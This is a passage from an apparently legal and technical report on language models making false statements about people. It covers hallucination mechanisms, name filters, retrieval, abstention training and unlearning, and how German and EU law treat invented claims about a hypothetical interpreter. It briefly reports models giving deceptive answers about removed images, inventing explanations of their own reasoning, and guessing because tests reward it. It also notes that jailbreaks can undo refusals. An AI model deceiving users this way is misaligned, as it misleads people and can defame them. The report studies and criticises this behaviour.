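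The Munich publishers and Campact could not have used the accuracy principle, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The Munich court expressly declined to apply the GDPR for that reason. Companies and associations can still sue under German law to protect their reputations. If the AI Overview had named the publishers' managing director and accused her of running the scam, she would have been a data subject and could have invoked the accuracy principle for the statement about her, but the companies would still have had to rely on German law.

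## Why language models make false statements about people and how these can be suppressed

According to the Munich publishers, Google's AI Overview mixed them up with other companies whose web pages the search had found. ChatGPT's story about Holmen has no known source. These errors probably arose in different ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. A language model can produce a sentence about a named person by recall, inference or fabrication.

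In recall, the model reproduces something from its training data or from a page a search has just retrieved. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many training texts mention it. Recall can still produce a false statement if the source is wrong or the model attaches a true fact to the wrong person. Copilot did the latter when it presented the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

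A model may infer the statement, in the lawyer's sense of deriving it from other facts about the person, and sometimes a name is enough. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what OpenAI's GPT-4o would generate about 303 ordinary EU residents. For 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, it was right at least 60% of the time. The model probably had little or no training data about most of these people, but a name often suggests a gender and a country, and a country suggests a language. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell such inferences from stored knowledge. They stress that the model also got less common traits right, such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are a reasonable guess for somebody with a Swedish name.

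A model fabricates when it has no relevant facts about a person and produces something that fits the form of the question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that makes it act as a chatbot. It continued with "Pickleball". Sentences that begin this way usually end with a sport, but the model had no facts about Michael Batkin that pointed to pickleball.

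One answer can combine recalled, guessed and fabricated details. ChatGPT may have recalled or guessed that Holmen came from Trondheim, and it very likely fabricated the murders. Readers can't tell these apart by the wording, because a model states recalled and fabricated details in the same confident tone. Asking the same question several times can help. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. An answer that changes is probably a guess, although a model can also make the same wrong guess every time.

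### The statistical account

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that fabrication is a predictable result of how companies build language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Later training turns this base model into a chatbot. They show mathematically that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in the collection is true.

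Kalai and colleagues relate a model's errors in writing to its errors in telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, then sorts them into true and false by the probability the model assigns to each. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. Models can sort and produce spellings correctly because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training data do not mention somebody's birthday, a model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones and will usually write a wrong one.

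For facts of this kind, they link the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that give a fact appearing nowhere else in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model gives answers it rates as fairly likely and how often those answers occur in the text it imitates. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

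Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5. If δ is zero, the base model will give a wrong date in at least 18% of cases. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. It is much weaker for small collections. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound is only about 8%.

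The singleton rate matters in the theorem because it estimates how many people the training data have missed, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample occur only once, then about a fifth of further birthdays drawn from the same source will belong to people not in the sample. The model has no information about those people, but it has learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it produces a date. Models may well remember the birthdays they have seen once, and the theorem does not imply otherwise.

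The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other, that each question has a single correct answer besides "I don't know", and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. The first assumption fits birthdays well but careers less well, because a person's education helps predict their job. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to lead to more false statements.

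Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their bound applies only to models that imitate text faithfully, so it does not show that the problem is incurable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. A company can therefore reduce false statements after pretraining, though the model will then imitate its training text less faithfully. The theorem also does not predict which falsehood a model will produce, so it explains why a model might be wrong about Holmen but not why it accused him of murder.

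### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, companies train their models further, partly to stop them from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade models has kept this from working better. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Guessing slightly raises the expected score, so a developer who wants a high score does best by training the model always to guess. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

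"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. For instance, a model could lose nine points for a wrong answer, gain one for a right answer and get zero for "I don't know". Answering would then raise the model's expected score only if the answer was more than 90% likely to be right. Guessing a stranger's birthday would lose almost nine points on average.

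OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a family of models released in August 2025, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web access. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

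This shows that the usual score can hide a large difference in hallucination. It is weaker evidence that scoring causes hallucination, since the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is also convenient for a developer, because much of the blame falls on tests that the whole industry uses. OpenAI can decide what to reward in training, whatever the public tests measure.

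### A signal for familiar names

To decline a question about a stranger, a model needs some way to tell strangers from people it has data about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal that could help with this in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components that often have a recognisable meaning. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

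One component was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these components in the chatbot version of Gemma. When they strengthened the unknown-name component, the smaller model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed the component, it refused far less often. Strengthening the known-name component made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

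Lindsey and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was then selling. In a chat, components that promote a refusal are active by default. Unfamiliar names make them more active, and familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answered that it could find no definitive record of him. For Michael Jordan, the components for known names suppressed the refusal, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name components for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

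This mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the answer is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the components for known names, which suppressed the refusal. When the researchers turned those components down far enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

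The Karpathy answer is between inference and fabrication. He works on deep learning, so a paper on deep learning is a sensible guess, but nothing about him pointed to that particular title. The example also suggests that people with a modest public profile may be at particular risk. A well-trained chatbot will decline to discuss an unknown person, and it has plenty of correct material about a celebrity. Someone named in a few dozen articles may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal but too obscure for the model to have the answer. Bernklau, whose name appeared in his court reports, fits this description. It is unknown whether Holmen does, because nobody has published an analysis of the model that generated the accusation against him.

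The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's answers by altering the components, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they had to use very strong interventions, and activating the components for unknown names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

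Later work shows that a familiarity signal cannot catch every error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to choose between the two names. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used little reasoning, it had answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong name, so it had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. *HACK* (2025) also examines hallucinations of this kind, for example when a prompt contains small mistakes.

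Hu and colleagues found that every model made fewer errors on these questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, although one might expect models to err towards the more famous name. The researchers suggest that the errors come from particular associations, such as a link between a name and a university or a prize. The link between Bernklau and the crimes he had reported on may be another such association.

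Companies could block hallucinations before users see them if they could detect them from a model's internal activity. Hu and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty did slightly worse. *HaluNet* (2025) combines several internal signals because a model can assign a high probability to an answer that has no factual support. A separate program that compared the answers with complete profiles of both scientists scored 0.99, but a company with a reliable profile of a person could give it to the model instead.

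### How often models are wrong about people

The table gives recent error rates from Hu and colleagues' scientist test and from a test in which OpenAI's models wrote biographies of notable people. The biography rates are the share of individual claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The outside information was a profile of each scientist in Hu and colleagues' test and web search in OpenAI's.

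| Model | Test and date | Errors without outside information | Errors with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | Scientists, July 2026 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | Scientists, July 2026 | 6.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | Scientists, July 2026 | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Scientists, July 2026 | 10.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | Scientists, July 2026 | 37.2% | 3.4% |
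| gpt-5-thinking | Biographies, August 2025 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Biographies, August 2025 | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The two tests are not comparable. Hu and colleagues designed their questions to mislead, and a model that declined to choose would have counted as wrong. Gemini's error rate may also be misleadingly low, because Gemini helped to write the questions. The biographies are closer to what people ask chatbots for. At an error rate of 3.7%, a biography with 50 claims would contain about two false ones. With web search, there would be about one false claim for every two biographies.

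Progress has not been steady. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, the error rate was 16% for o1, 33% for the later o3 and 48% for o4-mini, according to Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026). GPT-5 reversed the trend on other tests, and newer models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in ChatGPT in August made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult prompts. OpenAI gave no separate figure for statements about people.

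None of these tests measures errors about private citizens, since the scientists come from Wikipedia and the biographies are of notable people. Somebody like Holmen appears in few or no training texts, so a model that tries to answer is more likely to be wrong about him than about a scientist with a Wikipedia page. A newer model may decline to answer instead, but these figures do not show how often.

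### Filters on names

The crudest way to suppress a false statement is to stop the chatbot from discussing the person. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not print the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that it replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before it reached the user.

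Willison (2024) lists five other blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza, then a board member of the Garante, the Italian regulator. Several had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, was the subject of false statements in March 2023 and, according to Willison, later settled with OpenAI out of court. A comment in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* links to a *Guardian* report in which OpenAI blamed the Mayer block on a glitch.

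A filter of this kind does not change the model. Willison notes that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, and software developers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get text containing the names. Any false association therefore remained in the model, and other companies' products could still display it. OpenAI offered Schrems the same measure when it told him that it could block his birth date but not correct it.

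The filter also suppressed far more than false statements. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer ChatGPT breaks when asked about two law professors* reports that a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even mid-conversation. An office manager who pasted in a staff list that included a David Mayer would have lost the conversation, whichever David Mayer it was. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which one the company had meant to protect. Turley (2024), a law professor who writes for the public, complained in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people who tried to research him with ChatGPT had received an error message for more than a year. He saw the block as a second injury after the defamation.

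A company could use a narrower filter, such as one that blocks only the combination of a name and a crime. But this requires software that recognises names reliably, and *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows in experiments that language models can miss ambiguous names. Staufer and Morehouse add that users can often get around filters on a chatbot's output, and that these filters are hard to adjust to the risk for a particular person. All these filters also depend on somebody discovering the false statement first, so a list of names could not have protected Holmen from the first answer about him.

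### Retrieval and training to abstain

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents, usually from a web search, together with the user's question. The model can then summarise a page about the person and rely less on its training data. In OpenAI's biography test, web search cut the error rate of gpt-5-thinking from 3.7% to 1.0% and that of o3 from 24.2% to 5.7%. In Hu and colleagues' test, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors once they had the scientists' profiles. That test was a best case, because the researchers supplied the correct profile for each scientist.

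A search of the open web may return a page about somebody else with the same name, or a page that is wrong. The model then repeats a false statement from a source instead of fabricating one. For a private citizen there may be no page, and the model must rely on its training or decline to answer. Retrieval also does not change the model's weights. OpenAI notes that many requests from software developers do not use web search, so the same model may describe a person correctly in ChatGPT and falsely in another company's product.

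A company can train a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the information. This probably strengthens the kind of default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as ones that relied on a broken tool, and rewarded it for reporting that they were impossible. In one test, the researchers asked about images they had removed. The older o3 gave deceptive answers in 87% of cases, and gpt-5-thinking in 9%.

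Abstention is the measure best suited to fabrication, because nobody has to know in advance which names a model will make false statements about. It can also work with little loss of correct answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and o4-mini declined 1%, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini's share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. But models do not always abstain when they should. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or badly posed, gpt-5-thinking abstained in only 53% of the cases in which it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

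Training a model to abstain does not remove its tendency to fabricate. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Batkin's sport in a chat, but named one when the researchers left out the chat format or activated the components for known names. Ordinary users cannot manipulate a model's components, but people who run an open model on their own computers can. The refusal can also fail in a normal chat, as the Karpathy example shows. If a company strengthens the refusal to prevent such failures, the model will decline more questions it could have answered correctly.

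### Editing and unlearning

Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. The main difficulty is that the old answer can come back when the prompt is reworded, as Nolte and colleagues found in their GPT-J experiment. GPT-J is an old and small model, so their result may not carry over to current ones. But Staufer and Morehouse also concluded in a 2026 research review that editing and unlearning still have trouble with large numbers of facts and offer weak guarantees.

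Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that one must determine which facts a model has memorised before any method of removing them makes sense. He describes a stored fact as an association between a person, a property and a value, such as a name, a place of residence and a city. ChatGPT may have such an association for Schrems's date of birth only if it keeps repeating the same wrong date, but an engineer could try to insert the right one whether or not it does.

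In Holmen's case, noyb asked for something close to this when it demanded that OpenAI fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. OpenAI could train the model on a few true sentences about Holmen, which might well stop the murder story. But this would put information about a private citizen into a model that may have held none. It could also make his name more familiar to the model without providing answers to most questions about him. If the mechanism behind the Karpathy answer is general, that familiarity might lead to new fabrications. No published experiment tests this for individual people, but Kalai and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

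Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The only fully reliable method is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights. Staufer and Morehouse report that researchers still struggle to establish whether unlearning has really removed information from a model. Further training or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's restrictions) can also bring the information back.

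Even perfect unlearning would remove only what a model can recall. It would help Bernklau, because a model that had forgotten his articles would probably no longer link him to the crimes in them, though the model would also lose the true information that he was a court reporter. For Holmen, there may be nothing to unlearn. When a user asks about somebody the model has forgotten, it can decline to answer or make something up, just like a model that never had any data about them. The same applies when companies remove personal information before training, as OpenAI says it does to some extent. These methods therefore prevent false statements about a person only if the model also declines to answer when it is asked about an unfamiliar name.

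## Whether a hallucinated biographical claim is a fact, an opinion or neither

A model can produce a false sentence about somebody by recalling it, inferring it or fabricating it, and the person who complains usually can't tell which. Whether the sentence is legally a statement of fact or an opinion depends mainly on what it says rather than on how the model produced it.

Anna Berg is a court interpreter. Her date of birth is 12 September 1986, she has no criminal record, and she has never missed a loan payment. She often posts online about trials that interest her. Several users ask a chatbot about her, and it produces these seven statements:

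- "Anna Berg's date of birth is 3 May 1984."
- "She has a 2019 conviction for fraud."
- "Judging by her posts, she is probably a lawyer."
- "She is untrustworthy." The chatbot gives no reason.
- "She is controversial because of her conviction."
- "She is likely to default on a loan." The chatbot's reason is that she has moved house three times in four years, which is true.
- "Anna slid the forged invoices into her bag." The user had asked for a short story about her.

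The model has no data about her date of birth and none that point to a crime.

The table assesses each statement on four questions. The first is whether evidence could settle it, which is the European Court of Human Rights' test for separating facts from value judgments. The second is whether the chatbot presents it as true, which distinguishes an assertion from recognisable fiction. The third and fourth are whether it rests on facts about Anna and whether those facts are correct. Both matter for the factual basis that a value judgment needs and for Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's definition of an opinion. The last three columns apply positions that lawyers developed for records such as credit scores, not for chatbot biographies.

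| Statement | Could evidence settle it? | Presented as true? | Based on facts about her? | Are those facts correct? | Facts-only position | Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius | Häuselmann and Custers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong date of birth | Yes | Yes | No | No facts | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Open to rectification |
| Fraud conviction | Yes | Yes | No | No facts | Inaccurate | Inaccurate, but not an opinion | Open to rectification |
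| "Probably a lawyer" | Yes | As likely | Yes | Yes | Exempt as an inference | Depends on the method | Open to rectification |
| "Untrustworthy" | No | Yes | No | No facts | Exempt | Not an opinion, result unclear | Excluded as a value judgment |
| "Controversial because of her conviction" | In part | Yes | Only on a claimed fact | No | Conviction inaccurate, "controversial" exempt | Inaccurate | Conviction open to rectification, "controversial" probably excluded |
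| "Likely to default" | Not for her alone | As likely | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Depends on the method | Covered, but hard to disprove |
| Line in a short story | Yes, if read as a claim | No | No | No facts | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Under all three positions, Anna has a claim over the date of birth and the conviction but not over the story. The positions differ on the statements in between.

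The facts-only column shows the strict version of that position, which exempts every inference. Its least convincing result is "Probably a lawyer", because Anna's employment contract would show whether she is one. For Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the result depends on whether the method was accurate enough for its context. Posting about trials is poor evidence of being a lawyer, since law students, journalists and interpreters also do it.

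According to Häuselmann and Custers, someone who wants data corrected must offer objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement is accurate. They derive this standard partly from a European Court of Human Rights case about a man's recorded ethnicity and from Dutch and German rulings. Anna can meet the standard for her job but not for the prediction about the loan, because nobody can yet verify what she will do. The right to rectification covers the prediction in principle, but a company could easily refuse her request.

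She would do better to challenge the method. Nobody tracks how many of the people a chatbot calls likely to default later default, so the company would have trouble showing that its model predicts defaults.

### A conviction based on no facts

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius published their article in January 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and its categories do not fit the invented conviction well. They class almost everything an algorithm concludes about a person as an opinion, which would include the conviction. But they also require an opinion to be based on facts about the person, and the conviction is not.

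One could try to remove the conflict by interpreting "facts" broadly. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that an algorithm can produce opinions about people who were never in its dataset. A credit formula does this for every new applicant. Perhaps a language model does the same when it applies what it learned from millions of biographies to the name Anna Berg.

The comparison with the credit formula fails because the formula also uses the applicant's own payments and income. In Anna's case, the only fact is her name. A name may support a guess about gender or language, but it is not evidence of fraud. If a name were enough to make a claim an opinion, every false statement about a named person would count as one.

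The conviction is not an opinion under Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's definition, which requires facts and a framework. The Oxford dictionary definition they quote is broader. It describes an opinion as "not necessarily based on fact or knowledge", which fits everyday speech, since people do have baseless opinions. But the narrower definition is more useful here because a regulator can examine the facts and the framework.

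A sentence reporting an invented conviction is a statement of fact, even though no fact supports it, because court records can show that it is false. A company might argue that its duty is weaker because Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius extend the accuracy principle from facts to opinions, and a fabrication is neither, but this confuses a fact with a statement of fact. Article 5(1)(d) also applies to personal data in general, without requiring that they be facts or opinions. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius say so themselves, and they see the principle as directed against "false or misleading information about individuals".

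The duty of accuracy is, if anything, stronger for an invented criminal conviction than for an opinion. A lender whose prediction turns out wrong can reply that its data were right and its formula was sound. A company whose model invented a conviction for Anna has no facts about her to defend, and no method of drawing conclusions from them. It can still argue that it took every reasonable step to prevent such statements, but that argument concerns how much accuracy it owes, and the statement is inaccurate even if the argument succeeds.

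The gap in the categories is more harmful when a model calls Anna "untrustworthy". No evidence could disprove this verdict, and no facts about Anna support it. It is therefore not an opinion as Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius define one, and their test cannot be applied because there are no facts or framework to examine. The facts-only position exempts the verdict from the accuracy principle, and Häuselmann and Custers exclude value judgments. Anna therefore lacks the clear claim against an invented verdict on her character that she would have against an invented crime.

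Anna could argue that "untrustworthy" implies a factual claim, because a chatbot's user will assume there is some reason for the verdict. Under German law, however, an implied statement is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers are bound to infer. In the case about Google's AI Overview, the publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way. LG München I refused to prohibit that claim because it did not appear in the overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. "Untrustworthy" could hint at fraud, gossip or missed appointments, so Anna would probably lose on this point.

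### The defence that all output is opinion

A chatbot company could argue that everything its model produces is opinion. The model only calculates which words are likely to come next, and the UK regulator, the ICO, calls many AI outputs statistically informed guesses. German courts treat a conclusion as an opinion if the average reader can recognise it as conjecture. The company could therefore say that every sentence implicitly begins with "the model's best guess is that", and that a guess is not inaccurate just because it is wrong.

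A language model does calculate probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next word. If it has produced "Anna Berg has a conviction for", it might give "fraud" a probability of 40% and "theft" 20%. The 40% is an estimate of how likely a text that begins this way is to continue with "fraud", not of how likely Anna is to have committed fraud. The text has already attributed a conviction to her before either word is chosen. A credit score, by contrast, estimates how likely the customer is to default.

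The defence would also make correct answers opinions, because the chatbot would use the same kind of calculation to give Anna's real date of birth or name the capital of France. The distinction between fact and opinion would then have no use. Software that transcribes court hearings also selects likely words, but if it turned "not guilty" into "guilty", nobody would call the mistake an opinion about the defendant.

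German courts have not accepted that machine authorship changes whether a claim is a fact or an opinion. LG Hamburg treated Grok's claim about Campact as a statement of fact. The Munich judgment is better evidence, because LG München I classified the claims in Google's overviews one by one. It held that the overviews made statements of fact when they said the publishers had links to dubious companies, left letters unanswered and kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, but expressed an opinion when they accused the publishers of luring customers into "subscription traps". The same system generated all of these claims, so machine authorship cannot have determined how the court classified them.

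US law is less clear. The Georgia court that dismissed Walters's claim against OpenAI relied on what one sceptical reader could reasonably believe. In July 2026, another judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision only lets the case continue, but it suggests that AI companies can't count on an early dismissal.

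In data protection law, the defence would help the company only if the accuracy principle covers facts alone. Darapaneni and colleagues report that in May 2024 the EDPB's ChatGPT task force took the view that the principle applies to a chatbot's statements about people. The task force did not regard the technical difficulty of preventing errors as an excuse. Nolte and colleagues treat it as undisputed that model output is probabilistic and often inaccurate, which assumes that a guess can be inaccurate.

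### How a sentence arose and what it says

Suppose the chatbot states flatly that Anna is a lawyer. It may have taken this from a law firm's page about another Anna Berg, inferred it from her posts, or made it up. The sentence is the same in each case, and her employment contract disproves it.

Whether the claim about Anna's job is true does not depend on how the model produced the sentence. That process matters when asking what the company could have done to prevent the error, or whether an evaluation has any factual basis.

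Häuselmann and Custers come close to mixing the two. They explain that AI inference means using a trained model, and then define inferred personal data as the result of automated inferences. Read literally, this definition makes every sentence a chatbot generates about Anna inferred data, including the invented conviction. This does not affect their conclusion, because they apply Article 16 to both facts and inferences. But a company could misuse the definition by calling the conviction an inference and then claiming that inferences are unverifiable. Häuselmann and Custers describe predictions as unverifiable, but a criminal record is easy to verify.

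Some sentences also imply something about what they are based on. "Judging by her posts, she is probably a lawyer" implies that the system had her posts. If it never retrieved them, that implication is false, even if Anna is a lawyer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions a report that Anthropic's Claude made up plausible explanations when asked about its reasoning. A regulator should therefore not accept the reason given in an answer as proof that the answer was based on facts.

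How a text is produced may also affect who is responsible for it. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trade mark infringement claim against a search engine operator whose AI summaries listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court held that the operator did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical means of presenting other websites' content. LG München I, by contrast, attributed the overviews to Google because Google alone controlled the AI and its algorithms.

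The two courts disagree about how much control a company has over generated text, but their cases were different. The Berlin case was about trade mark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. The websites in that case had also compared the perfumes, while some of the claims in the Munich case appeared on none of the linked pages. An invented conviction is more like the Munich claims, since there is no other website to hold responsible. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google objects to the judgment, so the Munich position may still change, but the conviction would not be an opinion either way.

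### Whether a system without beliefs can have an opinion

If a chatbot believes nothing, it arguably cannot have an opinion about Anna. German courts define an opinion by the speaker's subjective relation to the statement, and a system without beliefs has no such relation. The chatbot may call Anna untrustworthy in one conversation and reliable in the next without any change in belief. Freedom of opinion also exists so that people can form and exchange convictions, and no conviction is involved here. Häuselmann and Custers have some sympathy for this view, since they think it may be premature to call AI inferences opinions.

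On the opposite view, a chatbot can express an opinion without holding a belief, because German courts interpret a statement as a reasonable audience would, whatever the speaker privately intended. A critic who praises a restaurant for money has published a value judgment, even if she hated the food. A rating agency has no mind, but it publishes assessments. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's definition does not mention belief either. And if a chatbot calls someone "untrustworthy", that is certainly not a statement of fact, and it is hard to say what it is if not an opinion.

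The argument from the audience is better for classifying a sentence, but the argument from belief is better when a court decides how much protection the sentence deserves, because freedom of expression protects speakers. LG München I dealt with classification and protection separately. In response to a search about one of the publishers, Google's overview had displayed "Yes" and a statement that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The court classed the statement as a whole as an opinion, although it found a factual core in the claim that many people knew of such practices.

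The court then gave that opinion little protection. Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but an algorithm had generated the statement, which did not express anyone's conviction. The court regarded the AI search mainly as a business activity. The opinion was also based mainly on an alleged link to dubious companies, which was false. German law sometimes protects criticism made without stated reasons, but the court did not need to decide how far that protection goes, because the overview included reasons and they were wrong.

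This supports treating the whole phrase "controversial because of her conviction" as inaccurate. If the company removed only the reference to the conviction, the chatbot would still call Anna controversial, but without any basis.

The Munich reasoning could also help Anna challenge the word "untrustworthy". Häuselmann and Custers exclude value judgments to protect the controller's freedom of expression, but doubt that it covers a machine's inferences. If nobody at the company has ever thought about Anna, removing the word overrides nobody's opinion. The reason for the exclusion is therefore much weaker for a chatbot's verdict than for a manager's appraisal of an employee. Anna would still struggle to say what the correct verdict is, so her argument better supports removing the word than replacing it.

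### Statements that are hard to sort

Chatbots often hedge, but a hedged answer can still contain a false factual claim. "There are indications that Anna Berg was involved in fraud" claims that indications exist, and for Anna there are none. This is so even though the wording looks more cautious than the invented conviction and a company might call it a conjecture. "Reportedly" likewise implies that somebody reported something. One of the Munich overviews included the claim that there were indications of scams in connection with the publisher, and LG München I prohibited that wording along with the blunter one.

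"Anna Berg may have committed fraud" is harder to classify. Its literal meaning is only that fraud is possible, which is true of almost anyone. But a user who asked who Anna is will assume that the chatbot had a reason to mention fraud, so the hedge does little to protect her reputation. A court that asks how a reasonable reader understands the answer would probably find that it implies suspicion, though it might class that suspicion as an opinion. In that case, the better objection is that the opinion has no factual basis.

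Some answers mix true and false claims. A biography of Anna might correctly give her town, her job and her languages, but falsely add the conviction. It could be assessed as a whole or claim by claim. For accuracy, it makes sense to assess each claim separately, because one can be false even if the rest are correct. But the correct details also make the false one more believable, so the harm can be greater than a low error rate suggests.

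The Munich court assessed each claim in the overviews separately, even when it appeared in the same paragraph as proven falsehoods, and granted eight of the ten prohibitions that the parent publishing company had requested. One of the two it refused concerned an alleged collaboration with a debt collection firm. The court considered this a statement of fact that did not damage the company's reputation, so the publishers had to prove it was untrue, and they did not. For the more damaging claims, Google had to prove they were true. This rule on the burden of proof comes from German reputation law, but the accuracy principle does not depend on whether a false statement is damaging.

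True statements can mislead when they appear together. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Anna Berg worked for Nordholm Ltd until March 2019. In April 2019, prosecutors charged the company's directors with fraud." Both sentences are true, but Anna reported the fraud, and readers may conclude that she took part in it. Under the German rule on implied statements, she would have to show that readers were bound to draw that conclusion, but many would just think that she had happened to leave before the charges.

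Data protection law may be more helpful here, because Article 16 also covers incomplete data. An answer about who Anna is seems incomplete if it mentions the fraud case but not her part in exposing it. She could ask for that fact to be added without proving that either sentence is false.

Answers also vary from one run to the next. LG Berlin II noted that the search engine generated new summaries for every query, so nobody could reliably reproduce them. Suppose ten users ask about Anna, and the chatbot mentions a fraud conviction to three, an acquittal to one, and no criminal case to the other six. A company might say that it has no settled position on Anna that could be inaccurate.

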